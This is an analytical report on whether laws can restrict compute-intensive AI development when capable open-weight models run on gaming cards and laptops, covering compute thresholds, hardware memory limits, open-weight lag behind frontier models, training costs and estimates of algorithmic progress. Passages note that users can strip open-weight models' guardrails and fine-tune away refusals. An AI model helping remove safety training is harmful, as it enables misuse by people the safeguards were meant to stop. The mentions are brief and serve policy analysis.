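# Can law restrict compute-intensive AI development when capable models run on gaming cards and laptops?

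## The argument and the terms needed to judge it

Compute is the computing power used to build or run an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The most capable models need a great deal of it, mostly from specialised chips in large data centres. For several years researchers have proposed laws that would slow, supervise or stop the development of such models by controlling compute, and governments have adopted a few. A common objection is that no such law can work, because capable models already run on hardware anyone can buy, such as a gaming graphics card or a laptop.

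Koonin (2026) gives a strong recent version of the argument in *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper. He compares AI with nuclear weapons, which require enrichment plants and rare materials that satellites can spot and inspectors can count. AI, on his account, requires nothing that can be monitored this way. Chips are on general sale, the methods are published, and a finished model is a file that takes seconds to copy. From the outside, a rented cluster training a 70-billion-parameter model looks like one forecasting the weather. "A bedroom (or a bunker) can be a laboratory", he writes. He accepts that a country can impose transparency duties on companies within its borders but denies that this constrains development worldwide, a narrower conclusion than people often draw from such remarks.

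In *AI Pause Regs Look Risky* (2026), on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years (his range is threefold to thirtyfold), so rules that begin with specialised chips and data centres would soon have to cover other machines as well. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* (2026) argues that a pause is "too late" because hackers have already used a freely downloadable model against Taiwanese government websites. Anthropic, an AI company that wants a worldwide pause according to Hahn's *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention* (2026), concedes that training is "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

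Put together, the argument has five premises.

1. Capable models run on consumer hardware, meaning gaming graphics cards and personal computers.
2. What runs on such hardware can also be developed on it, now or soon.
3. Where one machine is too small for the job, its owner can pool it with many others.
4. Law works only through activity it can detect or through a few suppliers on whom everybody depends, and neither route covers consumer hardware.
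5. A restriction that misses private work is not worth having.

Therefore law cannot restrict compute-intensive AI development.

The first premise is about using a finished model, while the conclusion is about making one, so the argument needs premise 2 to connect them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes the same distinction: a country that can cheaply run somebody else's model may still be unable to train its own. Premise 3 is a fallback, since a large model that can't be trained in one home might still be trained across ten thousand. Premise 5 is a value judgement rather than a technical claim. Without it, the other four show only that some development would escape the law. How much can escape (the leakage) before a restriction stops being worthwhile is then a question of degree. Whether anyone ought to restrict AI development is a separate question from whether restriction is feasible.

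The evidence on premise 1 is in *Running a capable model on a gaming card or laptop*, on premise 2 in *Training a frontier model on the same hardware*, and on premise 3 in *Training one model across many scattered machines*. Several sections cover premise 4. *Compute thresholds in law and how they age* covers what the law measures, and the sections on chips and on cloud providers and data centres cover the suppliers. *What legislatures have the power to forbid* and *How biotechnology law has and has not reached private work* examine whether law depends only on detection and suppliers. *Bans on large training runs and how much hidden work they can tolerate* covers premise 5, and *What the evidence supports* returns to the conclusion.

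### Training, running and counting

Training produces a long list of numbers, called weights. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), from the research company Answer.AI, prints the first ten weights of Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta. They begin 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004, 0.0012, and the full list has about 70 billion entries. The numbers do nothing until a program loads them and uses them to turn an input into an output.

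Training is the computation that sets those numbers. The developer runs vast amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The first and largest stage is pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines fine-tuning as adapting a model, after its initial training, by training it on additional data. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that this typically needs much less compute than pretraining. Inference is running the finished model, as when someone types a question and the model computes an answer.

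Sastry and colleagues estimate that training a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability of its day) takes tens of thousands of chips, while running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen. Inference across all copies still took up most AI compute when they wrote, because millions of people used the popular models.

Two similar-looking units measure this work. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic, and the size of a job is its total number of FLOP. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or cluster. Multiplying speed by running time gives the total FLOP.

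Laws set limits on both the total number of operations in a training run and the number of operations a cluster can perform per second, and people who quote legal thresholds sometimes confuse the two. *Small models, big threats* (2026), a paper on the risks of models that need little compute, estimates that predicting the structures of 559 proteins with the AlphaFold system takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations (FLOP). A hypothetical machine performing 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in somewhere between 17 minutes and three hours. Training AlphaFold 2 took fewer than 10²³ operations, according to Heim, Anderljung and colleagues in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. The same machine would need about 32 years to perform 10²³ operations.

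Since weights are a file, a developer can keep them private or publish them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, modify and run. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, gives the example of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Once people have copied the weights, the developer cannot recall them. An open-weight model may still be too large to run on consumer hardware. In *local ai comes from china and fits on a consumer gpu* (2026), a user who runs models on a gaming laptop complains that nobody says plainly that "open" and "hostable" are different things.

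### A gaming card, an Apple laptop and a data-centre chip

Whether a model fits on a machine depends first on memory. To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold the model's weights in memory that the processor can reach quickly. Seventy billion weights at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes (GB). Storing each weight at lower precision shrinks the file but somewhat reduces the model's quality.

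A gaming card contains its own memory and a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip originally designed to draw images. The gaming laptop just mentioned has 24 GB of this memory. When a model is too big for the card's memory and has to use the computer's main memory as well, performance drops sharply, according to the blog Jason vs the Noise (2026).

Apple's own chips, called Apple silicon, avoid that problem because the main processor and the graphics processor share one pool of memory. A basic Mac mini has 16 GB, while a Mac Studio or the most expensive MacBook Pro can have 128 GB. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that the MacBook Pro's maximum did not change between May 2024 and May 2026. Because of this shared memory, people often cite Apple laptops in support of premise 1. Raffel, in *small personalized language models as a meaningful step*, points to Qwen3.6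 35B-A3B, an open-weight model that runs at useful speed on a recent MacBook Pro. On one widely used index, it scores about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a proprietary model from Anthropic.

A data-centre AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 descends from the same graphics processors but is designed to work in large numbers. Very fast memory sits in the same package as the processor, and high-bandwidth links connect each chip to the others so that thousands can train one model together. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. The H100 has also become a unit of measurement. One H100-equivalent is the amount of other hardware that matches the computing speed of one H100.

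### What a restriction might be

People who say that law cannot restrict AI may have different laws in mind. Koonin separates rules on the use of AI, for instance in hiring or medical diagnosis, from rules on the development of more capable systems, and considers rules on use workable. Current proposals include both kinds. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses would be the most feasible international agreement. He thinks an agreement on tests before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that build improved versions of themselves harder still. Of the three, only the speed limit would restrict development itself.

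Rules on development take at least four forms, and the debate tends to run them together.

A ban forbids something outright, such as training runs above a certain size, the building of new capacity, or the possession of chips. According to Free Beacon, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have a bill that would outlaw building more AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports. On possession, If Anyone Builds It's *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips* accepts that individuals could not legally own more than, say, eight unmonitored H100s, and notes that nine would cost at least $270,000.

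A licensing requirement forbids an activity unless an authority has first given permission. Sastry and colleagues describe a version that would require a licence to access a large amount of AI compute, or to use it for particular purposes. Critics fear that licensing would create barriers to competition and that regulators would end up serving the firms they regulate. In the United States, a presidential order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme for sharing models with federal evaluators. Koonin notes that the order expressly rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing.

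Under a duty to report, the activity stays lawful but the developer has to tell the government about it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, for example, required companies to notify the government of training runs above a compute threshold and to disclose large computing clusters. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

A limit on sales restricts the supplier rather than the developer. The US export controls of October 2022 barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, with exceptions for consumer-grade chips. In October 2026, a group of more than two dozen researchers went much further and proposed a "hardwired pause". Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain the proposal in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models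 and instead make inference-only chips, which would run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations that training needs.

Each form of restriction depends on something different. A ban on large training runs needs a way to detect them. A limit on sales applies before the buyer has computed anything, and it needs a manageable number of sellers. A reporting requirement gives the state information, and it depends on developers preferring to comply rather than hide. Inspectors' inability to see what a laptop is computing therefore matters more to some restrictions than to others. Supporters of restriction do not dispute this limit on inspection. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* (2026), by members of the hardwired-pause group, grants that it may be impossible to detect someone training a small model on a single computer.

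### Four properties of compute, and the hardware left out

Sastry and colleagues gave the first full statement of why compute might be governable. Their paper has nineteen authors, several of them at OpenAI when it appeared, and they stress that being an author does not mean agreeing with every claim. The paper bases its case on four properties of compute.

Compute is detectable because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, buildings as large as several football fields and a correspondingly large power supply. It is excludable because a user has to own or rent the chips, and whoever holds them can cut the user off. By contrast, anyone can copy a method once it has been published, and the US government failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s for this reason. Compute is also quantifiable, since one can count chips and measure their speed, memory and links.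 Its supply chain is concentrated, with a single company or a handful controlling several steps.

The authors rate the inputs to AI, and the trained model that comes out, on each property:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
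| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

In the last column, the authors rate a trained model as hard to detect, and they say that finding the computers running individual copies would be extremely difficult. This matters for anyone who objects that capable models run on laptops, because the authors' case is about the stage before the model exists.

They list weaknesses at that stage too. Finding a data centre does not reveal what its machines are computing, and training spread over many sites could make compute less detectable. Better methods also keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires. In their summary of the paper, Heim and colleagues say that the importance of this last weakness depends on the law's aim. Keeping a fixed level of capability out of general reach gets harder every year. But if the aim is to govern the most capable models at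 any given time, those models will probably still come from a few large developers, as long as more compute keeps producing better results.

Kirchner (2022) raised an objection about ordinary hardware before the paper appeared. In *Compute governance*, a LessWrong forum post, he observed that existing proposals all rested on the assumption that advanced AI needs leading-edge specialised chips, and that supply-chain analysts had mostly left out commodity hardware. He asked whether researchers needed the specialised chips or just found them convenient. His example was SLIDE, a method published by Chen and colleagues in 2019. Only a small part of a neural network responds strongly to any given input, and SLIDE uses hashing, a search technique, to find that part and skip the rest of the arithmetic. On one task, it trained a network 3.5 times faster on an ordinary 44-core processor than the usual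 method did on a Tesla V100, a data-centre GPU of the time. Kirchner pointed out that if this held generally, people could get round controls on AI chips by buying second-hand commodity hardware, which has a far larger market.

Kirchner doubted that it would hold, because few researchers had taken up the method, it suited only some kinds of network, and nobody had shown that it worked at very large scale. He was also writing about central processors, the general-purpose chips in every computer, whereas the present argument rests on gaming GPUs and Apple silicon. The omission he noticed remains, but by 2024 it was deliberate. Sastry and colleagues define "AI chips" as high-end, data-centre-grade chips and recommend leaving small-scale compute out of regulation, partly to protect privacy. They add that consumer chips are growing more powerful and could eventually be used for the purposes that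 export controls are meant to prevent.

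## Running a capable model on a gaming card or laptop

Premise 1 is false if it means that people can run the best existing models on a gaming card or laptop. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private, which alone rules this out. The premise could also mean, more weakly, that an ordinary buyer can run a model about as good as the best one from a year or so earlier. There is good evidence of this for answering questions, but much less for long tasks.

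### What has to fit in memory

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, worked out the limits for two top Nvidia gaming cards, the RTX 4090 with 24 GB of memory and the RTX 5090 with 32 GB. The model's weights take up most of that memory. Some also goes to the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the context (the text the model has read and written so far) to avoid recomputing them. Overhead, such as Nvidia's own software, takes a little more.

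Model weights usually take two bytes (16 bits) each. Quantisation shrinks them by rounding each weight to one of a small set of values. Four bits allow only sixteen values, so the program divides the weights into small blocks and keeps a scaling factor for each block. The scaling factors bring the average size to slightly more than half a byte per weight, and Epoch AI uses a figure of 0.54 bytes. At that rate, the 70 billion weights of Llama 3 70B shrink from 140 GB to about 38 GB, which is still too much for either card. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* puts the usual loss of quality from four-bit quantisation at one to three points on an index where the best laptop models score in the forties.

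For the 24 GB card, Epoch AI allows about 7.1 GB for a context of 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and about 2.1 GB for overhead. That leaves 14.8 GB, enough for about 27 billion parameters (weights) at 0.54 bytes each. The same calculation gives 42 billion for the 32 GB card, and Epoch AI puts the ceiling at about 40 billion.

These ceilings depend heavily on context length. Reasoning models write out long workings before they answer, sometimes averaging 20,000 tokens, and Epoch AI calculates that the cache would need about 16 GB at that length. The 24 GB card would then have room for only about 11 billion parameters.

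Newer models seem to need less memory for each token of context. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* tested a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba on the 32 GB card. The model's weights take about 17 GB at four bits, which left at most 15 GB for context. The popular program llama.cpp could still reserve space for the full context of 262,000 tokens, so unless some of it spilled into the computer's main memory, each token took less than a tenth of the space that Epoch AI had assumed.

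### Why memory speed sets the pace

A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read every weight that the model uses. On home machines this reading generally takes longer than the arithmetic, so dividing the memory speed by the amount of data read per token gives the maximum number of tokens per second. Tom's Hardware lists the RTX 5090's memory speed as 1,800 GB per second. With 17 GB of weights to read for each token, the card can write at most about 106 tokens per second, unless the program uses a trick such as predicting several tokens in one pass.

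Apple's computers offer more memory, but it is slower. According to Apple's *MacBook Pro Technical Specifications*, the top laptop, with the M5 Max chip, has 128 GB at 614 GB per second. After the same 9.2 GB is set aside for context and overhead, about 119 GB remains, enough for 220 billion parameters at four bits, or more than five times what the RTX 5090 holds. But a model that filled this space and used all its weights for every token would write no more than five tokens per second, roughly the speed at which people read. With the 17 GB model, the MacBook could write at most 36 tokens per second, a third of the gaming card's maximum.

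The table applies the same arithmetic to four current machines. The desktop's specifications come from Apple's *Mac Studio*. The Mac figures are generous, because the model shares memory with the operating system and other programs.

| Machine | Memory | Memory speed | Largest model at four bits | Ceiling with a 17 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 GB | 1,800 GB/s | 40 billion parameters | 106 tokens/s |
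| MacBook Pro, M6 | 32 GB | 170 GB/s | 40 billion parameters | 10 tokens/s |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Max | 128 GB | 614 GB/s | 220 billion parameters | 36 tokens/s |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | 930 billion parameters | 71 tokens/s |

"It runs on a laptop" can therefore describe models of very different sizes. The standard M6 MacBook Pro has 16 GB of memory, which by the same calculation holds about 12 billion parameters.

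Mixture-of-experts models partly avoid the trade-off between size and speed. Most of their weights belong to separate groups called experts, and the models use only a few groups for each token. All the weights still have to be in memory, but the processor reads only the active ones. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* compares this design with a conventional one on a MacBook Pro with the older M4 Max chip. A conventional 70-billion-parameter model generated 8 to 12 tokens per second. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, which has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them per token, generated 40 to 60. The mixture-of-experts design suits machines with plenty of moderately fast memory, and Apple is no longer the only company that sells them. *Thin, Light and Built for Everything*, an announcement on Nvidia's blog (Rastogi, 2026), lists six makers of Windows laptops with up to 128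 GB of shared memory.

The largest of these machines are consumer hardware in the sense that anyone can order one. RedShark News reports that the M5 Ultra Mac Studio starts at $5,499 in the United States, up from $3,999 for its predecessor, and that price includes 96 GB of memory rather than 512 GB. iClarified (2026) reports that Apple withdrew the previous model's 512 GB option during a memory shortage in 2026. For the largest open-weight models, Apple (2026) suggests linking several Mac Studios by cable, and claims that four of them produce output up to three times as fast as one.

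The owner of a gaming card can also keep most of a model's weights in the computer's main memory. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) relays a claim by the developer Axel Labs that it ran a 748-billion-parameter model this way with a single RTX 4090. At four bits per parameter, such a model takes about 400 GB, so running it would have needed far more main memory than a gaming computer normally has. Epoch AI left such arrangements out of its limits because they are slower.

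### How far behind the frontier

Epoch AI's main aim was to measure the capability of models that fit on a gaming card. It compared the best open-weight models small enough for the top gaming card of the day (up to 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090) with the best models of any kind. On each of four measures, it fitted one straight line to the leading small models' scores by release date and another to the frontier models' scores, then calculated the average time gap between the two lines.

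| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Hard multiple-choice questions in science | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several tests | 6.3 months |

Individual scores show a similar pattern. In July 2025 EXAONE 4.0 32B, a small model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier. By August 2025 the frontier had reached 85%, with GPT-5.

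The four lags are not independent, since the Artificial Analysis index includes the first two tests. The longest lag comes from LM Arena, the only measure based on users' preferences. That fits the study's warning that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. But the small models were catching up in LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year against 80 for frontier models. Epoch AI also thinks that accepting slower output or harsher rounding would make larger models usable on the same hardware and shorten the lag modestly.

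The data end in August 2025. The scores behind a later Epoch AI study are newer and use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, scored 145 on its release in February 2026. A model of that size fits on an RTX 5090 at four bits. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scores 147. The small model was therefore slightly behind a frontier model ten months older, which puts the lag towards the long end of the original 6-to-12-month range. This compares only two models, so it doesn't show a trend, and the small model's score has a wide margin of error (141 to 151).

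*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracked the highest-scoring open-weight model that the most expensive MacBook Pro could run within 128 GB of memory at five tokens per second or faster. The best score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 33 in October 2025 and 47 in May 2026. The article says this means intelligence doubled every 10.7 months, but a score of 40 does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 20. The scores also come from full-precision models on servers, so the copies that run on the laptop do somewhat worse.

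In May 2026, the highest-scoring model that a 128 GB laptop could run was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. It fits only because a programmer compressed most of its experts to about two bits per weight, which brought the model to 80.8 GB. Qwen3.6 27B scored one point lower and needs 15 GB, so it can run on a 24 GB gaming card.

Both models have successors. Tom's Hardware says Qwen 3.8 27B caught the attention of everybody with a high-end gaming card, and it is probably the strongest model that fits on one in late 2026. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the model in the Axel Labs claim, no longer fits on a laptop, because it would take more than 210 GB even at its predecessor's compression. At four bits per weight it fits on a 512 GB Mac Studio, which makes it one of the strongest candidates for a single Apple machine.

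### Open-weight models of any size

The best model that fits on a gaming card can't be better than the best open-weight model of any size, so it must trail the frontier by at least as much when measured the same way. Epoch AI measured the gap for open-weight models of any size from January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its index and found the last date on which the frontier was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It grows to six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the closed model it is catching. An earlier study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a gap of three months.

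*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap between open-weight and closed models is closing faster with each generation. The paper measures how long open-weight models took to match the closed models that began each era. For the reasoning models that began with o1, it took 8.5 months. For models that do long tasks on a computer, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after six months. These results are consistent with the slight widening that Epoch AI found, because the paper measures the time taken to match a fixed model, while Epoch AI measured the distance to a frontier that keeps moving.

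Open-weight models are estimated to lag a little further behind the frontier on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks and as Claude Opus 4.5 on longer attacks against simulated networks, a lag of four to seven months. AISI's earlier internal tests had found a gap of six to ten months. CAISI, its American counterpart, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put GLM-5.3, by then the best open-weight model, six to seven months behind the frontier.

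All these lags probably understate the gap. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. The leading closed labs also withhold some of their best models, so outsiders can't score them. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, but say they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

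### Long tasks on a slow machine

Epoch AI's gaming-card study tested models on answering questions. Much of what people now want from AI, and much of what worries governments, is agent work, in which a model plans a task, runs other programs, reads the results and continues for hundreds of steps, filling its context as it goes. On recent MacBook Pros, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, output slows by 30 to 50 percent once the context passes about 10,000 tokens, and the larger mixture-of-experts models become barely usable beyond 64,000. On the RTX 5090, Tom's Hardware waited about half an hour for the first token at long contexts with llama.cpp. The testers took that as a sign of broken software, and another program may well do better, but the result still shows that a model can fit on a card and be too slow to be useful for a long task.

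A single card also limits how much text a model can produce. At 20 tokens per second, an agent takes about 14 hours to write a million tokens. A company with a data centre can run a thousand such agents at once, while the owner of a single card mostly has to run them one after another. This hardly matters to someone who wants the answer to a single dangerous question, but it matters a good deal to anyone who hopes to attack many networks at once or automate research.

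Even a local-AI enthusiast's forecast puts gaming cards well behind the frontier. Osman (2026), the founder of a local-AI company, predicted in the talk *The Desktop Frontier* that one RTX 5090 would run a model in the class of GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, so that means December 2027 at the earliest. AISI rated GLM-5.2's longer attacks as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. If both the forecast and the comparison are right, a gaming card will reach that level about two years after the frontier did, which is at least twice the lag that Epoch AI found for most kinds of question. Given Osman's interest in local AI, any bias in the forecast is more likely to make the wait too short than too long.

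### Weights that nobody can recall

The weak form of premise 1 still holds, and it limits what a government can achieve by regulating the developer. When a company offers a model only through its own servers, it can refuse requests, close accounts, change the model or withdraw it, and a government can order it to do any of these things. Once other people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this to their copies, which keep working even if the original download is deleted.

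Users can also remove an open-weight model's guardrails, the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, which covers the AISI tests, explains that this is possible because nobody controls access. Users can also run these models without anyone else seeing what they do. Apple advertises its Mac Studio partly by promising that people can run very large models on it with complete privacy.

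A restriction on development therefore comes too late for any model already published. A government could make it an offence to possess or run particular weights, but that would regulate use, and enforcing it would mean inspecting private computers. A law that aims only to keep a specific ability out of general circulation, such as breaking into networks without help, has to take effect before anyone publishes weights with that ability. By the cyber estimates, lawmakers would have four to seven months after the first closed model shows it. AISI similarly concludes that this gap limits the time defenders have to prepare.

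Laptop owners are still running copies of models that someone else trained. Nearly all the small models in Epoch AI's study came from companies, including Alibaba, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and LG. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train gpt-oss-120B, which runs comfortably on an expensive laptop. If these companies stopped training or publishing new models, people would keep the ones they had already downloaded, and could compress them better and fine-tune them for new purposes. To get a more capable model, they would have to train it themselves.

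## Training a frontier model on the same hardware

Premise 2 is that a model that runs on consumer hardware can also be developed on it, now or soon. This is not yet true of frontier models, which take more than a hundred thousand times as much compute to train as one gaming card can supply in a year. It is already true of small models of a kind that impressed people in 2019, and of modified copies of larger models that a company has already trained. The "soon" part of the premise is harder to dismiss, because the compute needed to reach a given capability falls every year, and estimates of how fast it falls differ by more than a factor of ten.

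### How long one card would take

The usual estimate of the number of operations needed to train a language model is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how the parameter should change. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, applied this rule to 809 language models. Dividing the number of operations by the speed the hardware sustains gives the training time.

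Epoch AI estimates that the company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. A gaming card that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, the speed of the hypothetical machine in the AlphaFold example, would need 5 × 10¹² seconds, or about 160,000 years, to perform that many. The assumed speed is a round number, but a card ten times faster would still need 16,000 years. Grok 4 is not an outlier, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations.

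Developers' own records of chip time support the same conclusion without any assumption about speed. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the final training run of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is about 3,500 years on a single H100. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model known for being economical to train, still took 2.788 million hours on the H800, a less powerful relative of the H100, which is 318 years on one chip.

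The small models that people run at home also took a lot of computation to train. The gaming card would have needed about 1,550 years to perform the estimated 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations used to train gpt-oss-120B. Sastry and colleagues contrasted the tens of thousands of chips that train a frontier model with the few dozen that run it. The difference arises mostly because training processes far more tokens. Training takes only about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, but a training set contains trillions of tokens, while a question and its answer may use a few thousand.

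Memory is a second obstacle. During training, the computer has to store the weights, a proposed correction for each one, and usually running averages of past corrections. A card that can run a 40-billion-parameter model therefore can't train one of that size from scratch, even slowly, without constantly moving data in and out of the computer's main memory.

### What people can train at home

The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters. Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that it originally cost $43,000 to $50,000 to train. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained an equivalent for $672. Gundlach attributes a factor of about ten to cheaper hardware and about three to fewer operations. The remaining factor of about two came from keeping the chips busier.

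Karpathy's model matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, after training on fewer than 30 billion tokens. That training takes at most 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations under the rule, or about a month on the gaming card. The smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, needed fewer than 10 billion tokens, so the card could train it in a day. Training on a Mac running at a tenth of the card's speed would take ten months for the large version and nine days for the small one.

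These times are calculations. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun compete to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed standard as fast as possible. They document every record in full, but they use eight H100s, so their progress is much better evidence about training methods than about gaming cards or Macs.

A GPT-2 trained at home doesn't start from anyone else's weights, but it may still depend on a larger model through its training data. Karpathy's training text, FineWeb-Edu, consists of educational web pages that Hugging Face selected using a classifier trained on ratings from Llama 3 70B. The resulting model is also weak. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) assumes that GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems.

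Fine-tuning gives the owner of a card much more for the same effort. By the same rule, training a 27-billion-parameter model on another ten million tokens, the length of several dozen long books, takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or four and a half hours at the card's assumed speed. To fit the job into memory, people commonly leave the original weights fixed, store them at low precision and train a small set of additional weights. This can change a model's style, teach it a specialised task or remove its refusals, but nearly all of its ability still comes from the company that originally trained it.

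In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example was DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and its training took 3% of the compute used to train BERT. A developer can also have a large model write training text for a smaller one, as Microsoft did for its Phi models.

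Distillation still requires someone to train the teacher model. Published figures for training compute generally count only the student's run, so they understate the compute behind distilled models. Epoch AI also points out that distillation reduces the compute needed to match a larger existing model, but does not help a developer go beyond the largest model so far. A ban on large training runs would therefore deprive home developers of new teachers, though they would keep the open-weight ones they already had.

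### Three estimates of algorithmic progress

The argument that consumer hardware will soon be able to train a model with today's frontier capabilities rests on algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Most researchers count better training data as algorithmic progress. If the compute needed falls by a constant factor each year, a capability that takes a data centre to train today will eventually be trainable on one card.

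Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others produced the standard estimate in 2024. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that they studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. By their central estimate, the pretraining compute required to reach the same performance fell by half about every 8.4 months, or a little under threefold a year. The 95% confidence interval for that halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Their statistical model predicts performance from a language model's size, data and date. It assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, an assumption Ho has since called "clearly false". Parker Whitfill argued that this error could make the estimate as much as nine times too fast.

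In December 2025, Ho and other researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind published the *Rosetta Stone* paper, with a central estimate of sixfold a year. They first combined 38 benchmarks to give each of 179 models a single capability score, C. They then assumed that

C = k × log(F) + b

where F is the training compute, k is the amount of capability that extra compute buys, and b measures the quality of the methods. To find k, they needed models that differed in compute and hardly at all in method. Three generations of Meta's Llama models qualified, with four models in each, and the average k came out at 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

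The estimate of k is weak because it rests on only twelve models, all from one company. The second Llama generation alone gives fourfold a year, and Llama 3.1 alone gives twentyfold. Across the three generations, the uncertainty ranges from no progress to fiftyfold a year. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff have proposed an international ban on training runs above a set size. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For each score level on the Artificial Analysis index, it finds the model that reached that level with the least compute so far, and measures how quickly this minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The estimated fall is sixteenfold or about sixtyfold a year, depending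 on how the levels are combined.

A few unusual models can dominate the result of this method. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Treated as a trend, that would be a fivefold gain every month, or more than 200 million-fold a year. MIRI's author gives a personal best guess of twentyfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and two hundredfold.

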